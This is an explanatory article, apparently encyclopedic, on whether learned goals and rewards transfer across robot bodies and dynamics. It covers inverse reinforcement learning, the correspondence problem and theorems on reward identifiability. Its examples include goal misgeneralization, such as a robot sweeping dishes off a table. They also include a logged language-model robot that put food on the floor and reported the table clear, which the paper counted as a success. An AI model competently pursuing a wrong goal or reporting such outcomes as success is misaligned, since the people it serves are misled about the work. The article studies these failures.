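# Whether learned goals keep their meaning when moved to another body or setting

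## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers often teach a machine a task once and then reuse what it learned on another machine or in another place. A factory may copy a routine from an old robot arm to a new one, and a laboratory may use videos of people to train a robot that has wheels and a gripper. A *task specification* is whatever defines what the machine should achieve. It can be a set of demonstrations, a numerical score, a picture of the finished state, or an instruction in words. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and AI safety have asked whether a specification still means the same thing after the move, and how anyone would notice if it did not.

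Suppose a person stacks four dirty dishes on a table and carries them to the kitchen counter. A machine watches and infers the rule "the table surface ends up empty", which fits everything the person did. An engineer then loads this rule into a wheeled robot with a push bar at the front. The robot works properly and follows the rule exactly, but it does so by driving its bar across the table and pushing all four dishes onto the floor.

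### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets out the standard framework. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where each dish is, whether it is whole and where the robot stands. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as lifting, pushing or driving forward. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, pushing a plate at the table's edge will very probably send it to the floor. A *reward function* assigns a numerical score to states or actions. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if it arrives two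 steps later. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Its *value* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect by following it, and training is a search for a policy with the highest value.

The person at the table supplied no reward function, only a *demonstration*, which is a record of states and the person's actions in them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain such records, assuming the demonstrator is an expert who acts (nearly) optimally. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the policy: a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it may still apply. The main difficulty, according to the survey, is that many reward functions explain the same demonstration,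 including one that is zero everywhere.

In the table example, this ambiguity arises if the learner's model of a person includes only one way of getting dishes off a table, which is carrying them to the counter. "Empty surface" then explains the person's behaviour as well as "dishes safe on the counter" does. If the model also included sweeping the dishes off with a forearm, a person who cared only about an empty surface would have done that, and the careful carrying would have been evidence against the "empty surface" rule.

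An agent's *embodiment* is its sensors, shape, actuators and low-level control. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, point out that these determine what a robot can perceive and do, and which strategies it can carry out. A new embodiment therefore changes the dynamics and often the available actions. For example, a robot with a push bar has no action that obviously matches a grasp. Researchers call this difficulty the correspondence problem. A new setting, such as a wet table, can change the dynamics while the body stays the same.

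### When a specification keeps its meaning

A workable criterion is that a learned specification keeps its meaning in a new body if the behaviour that best satisfies it is also close to the best under the intended specification. The motion itself can change. Ai and colleagues distinguish transfer that preserves a motion from transfer that finds another way to the same goal. In their example, one robot can unfold a garment by shaking it, while a robot that cannot move as fast has to unfold it slowly and in stages.

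For rewards, the criterion has a formula. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the *suboptimality* of a learned reward $\hat r$ under dynamics $P$ as

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat r, P) = V_P^{\star}(r^{E}) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r^{E}).$$

Here $r^{E}$ is the intended reward, the one the expert pursued, and both terms measure value by it. The first term is the highest value that any policy can reach under $P$. The second is the value of $\pi_P(\hat r)$, the policy that is optimal under $P$ for the learned reward $\hat r$.

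Arora and Doshi explain why directly comparing two reward functions, or two policies, works poorly. Doubling every reward changes the reward function but not the best behaviour, while two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Two policies can likewise differ only in a single state that decides the whole task. Comparing values avoids both problems but requires knowing the true reward.

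To put made-up numbers on the table example, suppose the intended reward is 10 for each dish that reaches the counter or a serving cart in one piece, and −10 for each dish that breaks. The learned reward is 10, given once, when the table becomes empty. The discount factor is 0.9, and rewards in the first step count in full.

The push-bar robot has two main options. It can nudge one dish per step onto a cart that stands flush against the table, for an intended value of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 34.39, or it can sweep everything to the floor in the first step, for an intended value of −40. Under the learned reward, nudging earns only 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, because the table is not empty until the fourth step, while sweeping earns the full 10. Sweeping is therefore optimal under the learned reward, but it has the lowest possible value under the intended reward, where its suboptimality is 34.39 − (−40)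 = 74.39.

The same calculation for other bodies gives quite different results:

| Body | Best achievable intended value | Intended value of the policy optimal for "empty table" | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, as the learner models one: all four dishes in one trip | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Arm on a rail that can release dishes only over the counter, one per step | 34.39 | 34.39 | 0 |
| Push-bar robot | 34.39 | −40 | 74.39 |
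| Robot with a dead battery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rail arm collects less than the person but still has a suboptimality of zero, because the formula compares it with the best the new body can do, not with the demonstrator. The dead robot also gets zero, which is correct because the formula measures what the specification calls for, and the specification did not cause the flat battery.

Without discounting, nudging and sweeping would both earn 10 under the learned reward, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. Villin and colleagues avoid such ties by adding a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, which guarantees exactly one optimal policy for each reward.

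"Nearly" also has to be defined with a number. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its suboptimality is at most ε under every member of the set. They allow this margin because exact transfer is unrealistic when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. The standard is still strict because the bound must hold in the worst case. For the three machines in the table, ε must be at least 74.39, although the average suboptimality is about 25. The choice of ε also depends on the scale of the reward, so a small suboptimality means little without knowing how much reward could have been lost.

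### Carrying over, failing, and doing something else

Three things can happen when a specification moves. The goal may carry over, as it does with the rail arm. The agent may visibly fail, with its wheels spinning and the dishes still on the table, which is a *capability failure*. Or the agent may competently achieve something other than what people intended. This is a *silent change of meaning*, so called because nothing stalls, crashes or reports an error.

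A physical robot never runs a perfectly optimal policy, so the loss that an observer measures combines the suboptimality of the specification with the effect of clumsy execution. Clumsiness can improve the outcome. If the push-bar robot jams before it reaches the table, the intended value is 0 instead of −40, and an engineer who repairs the wheels makes the outcome worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study trained agents that keep their skills but use them for the wrong goal. They conclude that incompetence risks accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

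Definitions differ in how much competence they require of the agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could also have done the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning. Otherwise they would call it a failure of capability. Suppose there is no cart, so the push-bar robot cannot put the dishes anywhere safe. Its best course is to leave them alone, which has a value of 0, while sweeping still has a value of −40. Sweeping would not qualify under Shah and colleagues' standard, but it does under the criterion of suboptimality. This looser criterion seems more useful for moves between bodies, since a new body will often be unable to do the original task at all.

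It can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a loss of capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in real settings the first may lead to the second. A robot that sweeps crockery onto the floor may soon get stuck among the pieces, and someone who arrives then would see that it is stuck but not the goal that led to it.

### Why success rates can miss the change

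A success rate is the share of trials that pass a test, so it depends heavily on the test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that yes-or-no outcomes may hide wrong placements, retries and excessive force. If the test checks the table only with a camera pointed at its surface, the push-bar robot scores 100%.

Something close to this has happened in simulation. *ConceptAgent* (2024) describes a language model that controls a robot, and includes the log of one run in which the robot was told to clear the dining room table in a simulated home. On the table were a knife, a salt shaker, bread, a pepper shaker, a lettuce and a potato. The robot put the first four on the countertop, though its first attempt with each one failed because the counter was out of view. With the lettuce, the second attempt failed too. The model then chose the floor because it was easier to see, put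 both the lettuce and the potato there, and reported that the table was clear. The paper's caption presents the run as a successful execution, although few people who ask for a clear table want their food on the floor. This is a single log, and it does not show a goal being moved from one body to another.

The "Tidy the table" task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) is a stricter test. A robot finishes only when every designated piece of waste is in its correct bin and every requested belonging is in the storage basket, and these conditions must still hold at the end. A robot that sweeps the table clear fails, but so does one whose battery dies, and a success rate scores both as zero. *SPECOLA* (2026) recounts that Kress-Gazit and colleagues object to success rate as the sole measure because it gives little information about how a robot failed.

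Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *ManipScope* how much a single success rate can leave out. They ran twelve trained robot policies in simulation, on eleven scenes in which the robot had to pick out the object that an instruction described, and they logged which objects moved. In 84.6% of the 9,587 failures the robot moved a wrong object, and in only 12.4% it moved nothing. The policies succeeded in 77.0% of trials in a scene that called for the smaller of two blocks, but in only 1.2% of trials in a scene that called for the block on the plate. They tended to take the smaller block anyway, so the high score in the first scene is weak evidence that they followed the instruction. Moving a wrong object doesn't prove that a robot ignored the instruction either, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the robot may have misperceived the candidates.

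### What the criterion takes for granted

The formula has $r^{E}$ in both terms, so it works only if the intended goal is already defined for the new body. Villin and colleagues ensure this by using one reward over the same states and actions in all environments and varying only the dynamics. When the bodies are a person and a push bar, the reward must be chosen with some care. The intended reward in the example depends only on where the dishes are and whether they are whole, so it applies to both bodies. A reward for a firm two-handed grip would not be defined for a robot without hands.

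Even in the simple version, someone had to decide whether a dish on a serving cart counts as put away, because the person never used a cart. The inventor of the numbers decided that it does. If the owner of the dishes disagrees, the best value the push-bar robot can achieve falls from 34.39 to 0.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address a milder form of this problem. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt paths, but the robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. They propose that the robot interpret the written reward as evidence about the intended one, given the settings the designer had in mind, and plan cautiously where this leaves the intended reward uncertain. A table-clearing robot built this way would have reason to avoid the floor, because no demonstration showed what a dish on the floor is worth.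 They still assume that a true reward exists and covers lava.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers the harder case, in which an agent replaces its whole model of the world and its old goal may have no definition in the new terms. There is then no $r^{E}$ to put into the formula, and the suboptimality has no value until someone decides how to extend the goal.

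### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theories of matching behaviour define precisely what could count as "the same" action in two unlike bodies. The theory of reward transfer can establish what a given set of demonstrations does and does not guarantee. For instance, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that some learning methods leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. This removes a guarantee, but it does not show how often transfer fails.

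Experiments with infants and animals can show whether a learner copies a demonstrator's movement or the result of that movement, but the experimenter has to infer the learner's goal from behaviour. In simulation, the experimenter writes the intended reward and can estimate both terms of the formula, usually in small worlds built so that two goals lead to different behaviour. Physical robots add real friction, sensor noise and breakage, but experimenters often reduce the intended reward to a pass-or-fail check. With language models that use tools, experimenters can change the available actions while keeping the model and the request fixed, but people usually have to judge from a log whether the model did what the request meant.

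## The theory of matching behaviour between unlike bodies

To ask whether a goal has kept its meaning in a new body, we first need a way to say when the two bodies' behaviour matches. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn point out in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* that even similar bodies can match in more than one way. When two people face each other and one raises her left arm, the other can copy her with the left arm or, like a mirror, with the right. If she opens a container of chocolate without tearing the paper, an imitator might also have to keep the paper intact, or might only have to open the container.

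In the general statement of the correspondence problem, an imitator watches a demonstrator pass through a series of subgoals. Starting from a corresponding state, the imitator must then find actions that its own body can perform and that lead it through corresponding subgoals. Most of the theory is an attempt to define "corresponding".

### The formal condition

Let $X$ be the set of states the imitator can be in, including the state of its surroundings, and $Y$ the same for the demonstrator. A correspondence has two parts. The *state relation* $\Phi$ is a list of pairs $(x, y)$ of states that count as corresponding, and the *action relation* $\Psi$ is a list of pairs $(s, t)$ of action sequences that count as corresponding. They must satisfy

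$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t)\in\Psi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi,$$

where $xs$ is the state that results when the imitator carries out $s$ from $x$, and $yt$ is the same for the demonstrator. In words, corresponding actions from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states.

The relations pair sequences of movements because a robot may need several movements to match one of a person's. They can also be many-to-many, and they can be partial, so a robot without legs can match a person's wave under a correspondence that covers only arms.

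On its own the condition excludes very little. If every state of the imitator corresponds to every state of the demonstrator, any pairing of actions passes. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that two agents will generally have many correspondences, and they add an error measure for choosing among them. They divide the demonstrator's behaviour into $k$ action sequences $t_1, \dots, t_k$, which lead through the states $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The imitator looks for sequences $s_i$ and resulting states $x_i$ that make the total error

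$$\sum_{i} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big)$$

as small as possible. The number $k$ is the *granularity*, meaning how many subgoals have to match. With $k = 1$, only the end result counts.

The choice of $d$ and $k$ separates kinds of copying that psychologists had described in words. If $d$ compares only actions, the result is *mimicry*. A robot that mimicked the person clearing the table could make the right lifting and carrying motions with nothing in its gripper. If $d$ measures only whether the imitator reached the goal that an observer attributes to the demonstrator, and $k$ is low, the result is *goal emulation*. Nudging the dishes onto a cart might then count as success. *Imitation* in the narrower sense matches both actions and states at a high granularity, so the robot would have to pick up, carry and set down each dish much as the person did.

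### A bishop imitates a queen

In *Through the Looking-Glass with ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn tried the framework in a simulated "chessworld", where chess pieces stand in for bodies and only the rules of movement matter. In one case, a queen moves three squares east and a bishop tries to follow. A bishop can never leave the colour it starts on, and the target square is the other colour, so the closest it can finish is one square away. The attempt scores 67% because the bishop has covered two of the three squares.

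The same case is easy to follow on a real board if the queen moves up instead, from a1 to a4, and the bishop also starts on a1. Where the bishop should go depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Where the bishop goes | Straight-line distance from a4 |
|---|---|---|
| The manner of moving: a slide of three squares | d4 | 3 |
| The displacement, in a single move | b2 or c3 | 2.24 |
| The end state, in any number of moves | a3, b4 or a5 | 1 |

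The bishop on d4 has copied the queen's action as well as a bishop can, but it is no closer to a4 than if it had stayed on a1. The distance measure also matters. If distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows, then a1, b2, c3 and d4 are all 3 away from a4, and no single move from a1 brings the bishop closer.

Now suppose the queen moved to a4 to attack an enemy piece on f4 along the row, with the rest of the board empty. The bishop cannot attack f4 from a3, b4 or a5. It can attack f4 in one move only by going to e5, which is 4.12 from a4 and so matches the end state worse than not moving. A bishop that minimises distance to a4 would score well on that measure but fail to attack the piece, which was the purpose of the queen's move.

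The chessboard also shows how demanding the formal condition becomes once $\Phi$ is specific. Suppose two positions correspond when the pieces share a square or stand on squares with a common edge, and the queen's "three up" is paired with a bishop sequence that ends two squares up. Starting from a1, the queen reaches a4 and the bishop a3, so the positions correspond. If both repeat their moves, the queen reaches a7 and the bishop only a5, and the positions no longer correspond. The bishop could have reached a7 by going four up the second time. The right counterpart of "three up" therefore depends on where the bishop stands, which a fixed pairing of actions can't capture.

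### What happened when experimenters varied the measure

Alissandrakis and colleagues built ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondences between Embodiments) to find correspondences automatically. It combines a simple generator that proposes actions, a library that stores which of the imitator's sequences go with which of the demonstrator's actions, and a routine that searches the imitator's own past moves for better sequences. In chessworld the generator was greedy, so every move it proposed had to bring the piece closer to the target. A knight imitating a queen's move three squares east can reach the target exactly in three hops, but one of them has to take it further away, so under the greedy rule it stops after one hop and scores 53%.

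Over a random walk of 2,100 queen moves, the knight's performance stayed mediocre without the library and the search, but reached 100% for long stretches with them. Alissandrakis and colleagues tried three standard distance formulas and found that the choice did not affect measured success. This finding is limited because all three formulas measure displacement, and none captures a purpose such as attacking f4.

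In a later test with simulated robot arms, the results depended on what the imitator compared with the demonstrator. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, used flat, jointed arms whose tips left a trail of paint. An imitator could compare poses (a state measure), changes of joint angle (an action measure) or brush strokes (an effect measure). With the action measure, an arm that grew from half the demonstrator's size to full size during training learned the pattern. An arm that shrank after learning a pattern kept it up to a point, then could no longer reproduce it, and recovered when it grew back. The effect measure gave very poor results because short arms cannot paint long strokes, although they can turn through the same angles as long ones.

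The action measure is not better in general, because it can give a perfect score to an arm that fails its task. If an arm's segments are all halved in length and it makes the same turns, it paints the same figure at half the size. That is fine if the task is to draw a loop, but if the task is to paint a line between two fixed points, the line will be too short to connect them.

Alissandrakis and colleagues also passed a pattern along a chain of three arms. The first arm, with three segments of length 20, demonstrated the pattern. The second, with two segments of length 30, imitated the first. The third, built like the first, imitated the second. The second arm's drawing looked different from the original, but the third arm reproduced the original perfectly. They present this single run as a proof of concept and credit the action measure with part of the success. The run shows that a behaviour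 can pass intact through a body that does not produce the original result.

JABBERWOCKY, the same group's system for robots that learn from people, matches only effects on objects. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues recorded a person moving three coloured blocks around a 50-centimetre square. The system then generated commands for two simulated imitators, a gripper above the workspace and a set of three wheeled robots that stood in for the blocks. It could match how far a block moved (*relative displacement*), where it ended up (*absolute position*) or where it was relative to the other blocks (*relative position*). It had similar options for rotation and for mirror images.

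Matching an object's displacement and matching its final position can require different movements. In a made-up example, a person slides a cup from 10 to 20 centimetres from the left edge of a table. If the robot's cup also starts at 10, matching either one puts it at 20. If it starts at 25, matching the displacement moves it right to 35, while matching the position moves it left to 20. More generally, Alissandrakis and colleagues state that no observer could tell these measures apart when the blocks start in the same layout and are moved in the same order, and that no imitator can satisfy all of them at once from a different layout.

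In their trials, the simulated robots matched the red block's absolute position, the green block's relative displacement and the blue block's relative position, as required. However, the experimenters had picked these measures by hand, and the system did not infer which one the person had in mind. Even when the measure is settled, it can be unclear what the robot should do. If the demonstrator moves a block 10 centimetres to the right and the robot's block is closer than that to the edge, JABBERWOCKY pushes it as far as it will go, but Alissandrakis and colleagues note that in another context it might be better not to move the block at all.

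### Does a match depend on who is watching?

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn conclude that whether two behaviours match seems to be "very much a subjective issue". Different observers may attribute different goals to the same demonstrator, and no absolute threshold separates success from failure. They imagine, for example, a bird that learns to copy an ultrasonic dog whistle. Humans cannot hear the whistle, so only those with special equipment can judge the copy.

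The bird is a weak example of how a match depends on the observer's criterion, because the unaided listener only lacks data and does not hold a different standard. Chess is a better example, because everyone sees the same board, and b2, a3 and e5 are each the best match under some reasonable measure. But two observers who choose the same state relation, error measure and granularity must calculate the same score. Saying that the match depends on a criterion is therefore a narrower claim than saying it is subjective.

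Some criteria are also wrong for a given purpose. If the bishop's owner wants to attack the piece on f4, a3 is the wrong square whatever measure an engineer programmed. To find out what an animal copies, such as a dolphin or parrot imitating its trainer, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn recommend building rival models with different error measures and comparing their predictions with what the animal does, so an observer can discover that they attributed the wrong goal. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also allow that an agent's behaviour can serve it without any observer, as when bacteria follow a chemical gradient towards food.

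The phrase "the same goal" is therefore incomplete until someone says which outcomes count as equivalent and which steps along the way matter. Sometimes the person who gave the demonstration can say. In other cases they may not have decided yet, because a person who slid a cup 10 centimetres may never have had a reason to choose between "10 centimetres to the right" and "to this spot". The table example with the serving cart has the same kind of gap.

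### Maps that preserve optimal behaviour

Later work tries to replace the observer's measure with something a learner can compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, use optimality. They describe each body with its task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a package of states, actions, dynamics, starting states and a reward function. Two MDPs are *alignable* if a *reduction* connects them. A reduction from the learner's MDP to the expert's consists of a state map $\phi$ and an action map $\psi$ that meet three requirements:

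- If the translated action is optimal for the expert in the translated state, the original action must be optimal for the learner in the original state.
- Every state and action that occurs in the expert's optimal behaviour must have at least one counterpart on the learner's side.
- Wherever the expert's behaviour is optimal, acting and then translating must give the same state as translating and then acting: $\phi(P_x(s,a)) = P_y(\phi(s),\psi(a))$, where $P_x$ and $P_y$ give the next state for the learner and the expert.

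The last requirement restates Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's condition using maps instead of relations. The other two add that the maps must be consistent with what is worth doing.

Given a reduction, the learner can translate its current state into the expert's, look up what an optimal expert would do there, and translate that action back. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the learner. Their proof assumes that states and actions are discrete, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that under any policy the agent can eventually get from every state to every other. They call this a weak assumption, since physics is largely deterministic and behaviours such as walking are cyclic. It excludes the example of the table with the dishes, because no policy leads from a broken plate back to a whole one. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible damage, where a change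 in a goal's meaning does the most harm.

A second limit is that the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the task means for each body. In Kim and colleagues' framework, a task is a label that two MDPs share, but each MDP has its own reward function. They note that "walking" needs different reward functions in two humanoids with different shapes.

In practice the learner has no access to its reward for the new task, so it cannot check the requirements directly. Kim and colleagues give it demonstrations of several other tasks by both bodies, and it searches for maps that work for all of them. They expect more tasks to eliminate more wrong maps, much as more training data helps an ordinary learning algorithm. But a map can fit every training task and fail on the next. For example, if both bodies only stand up and jump on the spot during training, a map that swaps left and right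 fits perfectly, but it will map a left turn to a right turn.

In simulation, the algorithm recovered the known correspondence between a pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart with an average error of 0.178, against 1.62 for the best of the methods that Kim and colleagues compared it with. After training on reaching tasks, it transferred policies between simulated arms for new targets, for pushing a block and for tracing letters, without further practice. It also found sensible maps between two-link and three-link arms and between three-link and four-link snakes, although these pairs may not exactly meet the definition of alignable. Those results support the algorithm, but the theorem does not cover them. If a task needs joints that the learner lacks, no reduction exists, but the algorithm will still return whichever maps score best.

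### Matching distances instead of points

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that works without the shared training tasks. It needs only one demonstration from the other body and a way to measure distance within each agent's own states and actions. The method checks whether the situations the learner visits lie at the same distances from one another as those the expert visits, without ever directly comparing a state of the learner with a state of the expert.

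The quantity it minimises is the *Gromov-Wasserstein distance*. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two situations that the expert visits and $y$ and $y'$ two that the learner visits, where a situation is a state together with an action. A *coupling* $u$ spreads the expert's situations over the learner's, and $u_{x,y}$ is the weight with which it matches $x$ to $y$. The squared distance is

$$\min_{u}\sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|\,d_E(x,x') - d_A(y,y')\,\big|^2\, u_{x,y}\,u_{x',y'},$$

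where $d_E$ and $d_A$ measure distance within the expert's and the learner's space. The result is zero when some matching preserves every distance. Mathematicians call such a matching an *isometry*, and rotations, shifts and reflections are examples.

Suppose an expert moves along a line and visits the points 0, 1 and 3. The distances between each pair of points are 1, 2 and 3. A learner on another line that visits 5, 6 and 8 gets a perfect score because its distances are the same. So does a learner that visits 10, 9 and 7, although it moves in the opposite direction. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the visits, as Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge, so a learner that visits 8, 6 and 5 does equally well.

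Their theorem assumes that one isometry connects the two agents' states and another their actions, and that together these preserve the rewards, the dynamics and the starting states. The policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is then isometric to an optimal policy for the learner, but it need not be optimal itself. In one of their experiments, the learner's maze was a reflection of the expert's, and the learner found an optimal route. They had expected this, because that maze is shaped so that every policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal.

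Another experiment had a different result. A simulated two-legged walker learned from a single demonstration by a simulated cheetah that had been trained to run forward. The walker learned to move either forward or backward, depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Both gaits imitate the cheetah well, but only the forward one does what the trainers wanted. This is a clear case of a silent change of meaning, because the walker is competent and satisfies its training objective, which favours neither direction. These two bodies also do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

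Running the method with different seeds makes it possible to find the optimal policy, as Fickinger and colleagues observe, but someone then has to pick the right walker from the results, which requires knowing that the goal was to move forward. Extra information could also be supplied earlier, as in *keypoint-guided* transport, which starts from a few known pairs of corresponding points. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists it as an alternative when such pairs are available. In the example with the lines, two known pairs are needed to fix the direction, because the learner can still set off either way from a single pair.

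### Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

De Blanc proposes a way to translate an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. The agent has a utility function $U$ that scores each state of its old model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution.

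To find $\phi$, he also introduces a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps until each model can replace the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the prediction should match the new model's. The two models should also predict the same observations. He scores any mismatch with a measure of the difference between probability distributions and reduces it with a simple search.

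In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and it wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches mapped the new rightmost cell to the old one with near certainty, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end, which agrees with most people's intuition.

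Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left. In the map that de Blanc reports, the fourth of the five new cells corresponds to that old cell with certainty, while the third corresponds to it with a probability of only 0.496. The agent would therefore go to the fourth cell, which is still next to the right end but is no longer third from the left. In the old corridor, both descriptions picked out the same cell, so a programmer who meant either would have written the same utility function.

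de Blanc proves no guarantee. He calls the method ad hoc, it applies only to models with finitely many states, it becomes too slow for large ones, and the search can stop at maps that are not the best available. He also holds the agent's sensor readings and motor commands fixed and describes them as properties of its embodiment. This is what protects the corridor agent from the walker's confusion, since "move right" means the same in both models and a mirrored map would predict badly. A new body takes that protection away. de Blanc leaves replaced sensors and motors to others, and anyone who wanted to use his method for a move between bodies would first have to say which of the new body's commands correspond to which of the old one's.

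## What theory says about rewards moved to new dynamics

The theory of reward transfer assumes that the old and new bodies share the same states and actions and differ only in their dynamics, so it does not address which commands correspond. A cart before and after someone crosses its steering cables fits this assumption, but a person and a push-bar robot fit it only after someone has defined states and actions that suit both. The assumption lets theorists ask precisely what a learner knows about the best behaviour under one set of dynamics after watching an expert under another.

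### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Suppose a delivery cart stands at a fork. Steering left takes it to the kitchen, steering right takes it to the cellar, and the run ends one step later. The intended reward is 10 for being in the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, steering left is worth 9 and steering right is worth nothing, so an expert steers left. But an expert who received 9 for steering left itself, and nothing for being in the kitchen, would behave the same way.

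These two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, a change to a reward function that has the form

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state and is zero once the run has ended. In the cart example, it is 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Steering left then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and being in the kitchen earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Over a whole run, the agent loses on leaving each state what it gained on entering it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot influence. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* recounts.

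The effect of moving a learned reward to new dynamics depends on whether the learner ties the reward to the next state or only to the current state and action. Suppose the new cart has crossed steering cables, so that steering left leads to the cellar. If the reward depends on the next state, the cart gets 9 points only when it arrives in the kitchen, so it steers right. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the cart gets 9 points for steering left, wherever that leads. It therefore steers left and ends up in the cellar, with a suboptimality of 9. The reward's meaning has changed, and the learner could not have foreseen this from the expert's behaviour.

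Rewards that depend on the next state have their own ambiguity, called *redistribution over next states*. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their average under the old dynamics stays the same. Suppose an action leads equally often to A or B. Rewards of 1 for both average 1, and so do rewards of 10 for A and −8 for B. If the alternative is to stay put for a reward of 0, an expert takes the action under either set of rewards.

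In a new body, the same action always leads to B, where it earns either 1 or −8. If the intended rewards are 1 and 1 but the learner learned 10 and −8, the new body stays put and misses a reward of 1. If the intended rewards are 10 and −8 but the learner learned 1 and 1, the new body takes the action and loses 8. Rewards for outcomes that the old body could never produce are unconstrained, because they have no weight in the average.

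### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* generalises this example in a theorem. The theorem covers any intended reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any choice of a number for each action in each state. Some redistributed reward always fits the expert's behaviour perfectly under the old dynamics, but has an average under the new dynamics equal to the chosen number wherever the two sets of dynamics differ. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

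The proof idea is algebra. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for A and B, and suppose the new body reaches A 51% of the time instead of 50%. The old behaviour requires $0.5x + 0.5y = 1$, and the adversary might demand $0.51x + 0.49y = -100$. The solution is $x = -5{,}049$ and $y = 5{,}051$.

In this example, small changes in the dynamics do damage only if the rewards are extreme. If every reward is between −10 and 10, then $x$ must lie between −8 and 10, and the average for the new body stays between 0.82 and 1.18. But if the new body always reaches B, the same limit allows its average to be anywhere from −8 to 10.

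*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the result to any behavioural data that a redistribution of the reward leaves unchanged. If the dynamics change, even in a single state, such data cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the intended one. This covers the three standard models of a demonstrator, one that always acts optimally and two that act with different kinds of randomness.

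Skalse and Abate test whether a learned reward is at least nearly right under new dynamics. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is small exactly when using one reward in place of the other does little harm. A reward and its opposite are at distance 1. They prove that, whatever behaviour the learner observes, the rewards that fit it include two at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics. The same problem arises with any other distance that tracks this harm in the same way, so they conclude that no one can guarantee transfer to arbitrary dynamics.

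Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for changes in the discount factor, which holds because potential shaping cancels only if the discount factor stays the same. Suppose steering right at the fork gives an immediate reward of 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, steering left to the kitchen is worth 9, so the cart should steer left. With a factor of 0.5, the kitchen is worth only 5, so the cart should steer right, but the learned reward still gives 9 for steering left. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a given behaviour.

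### A demonstrator without influence

An expert who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. *Entropy regularization* is the bonus for randomness that Villin and colleagues use to avoid ties. With it, the agent's best policy is to choose each action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(s,a')/T}},$$

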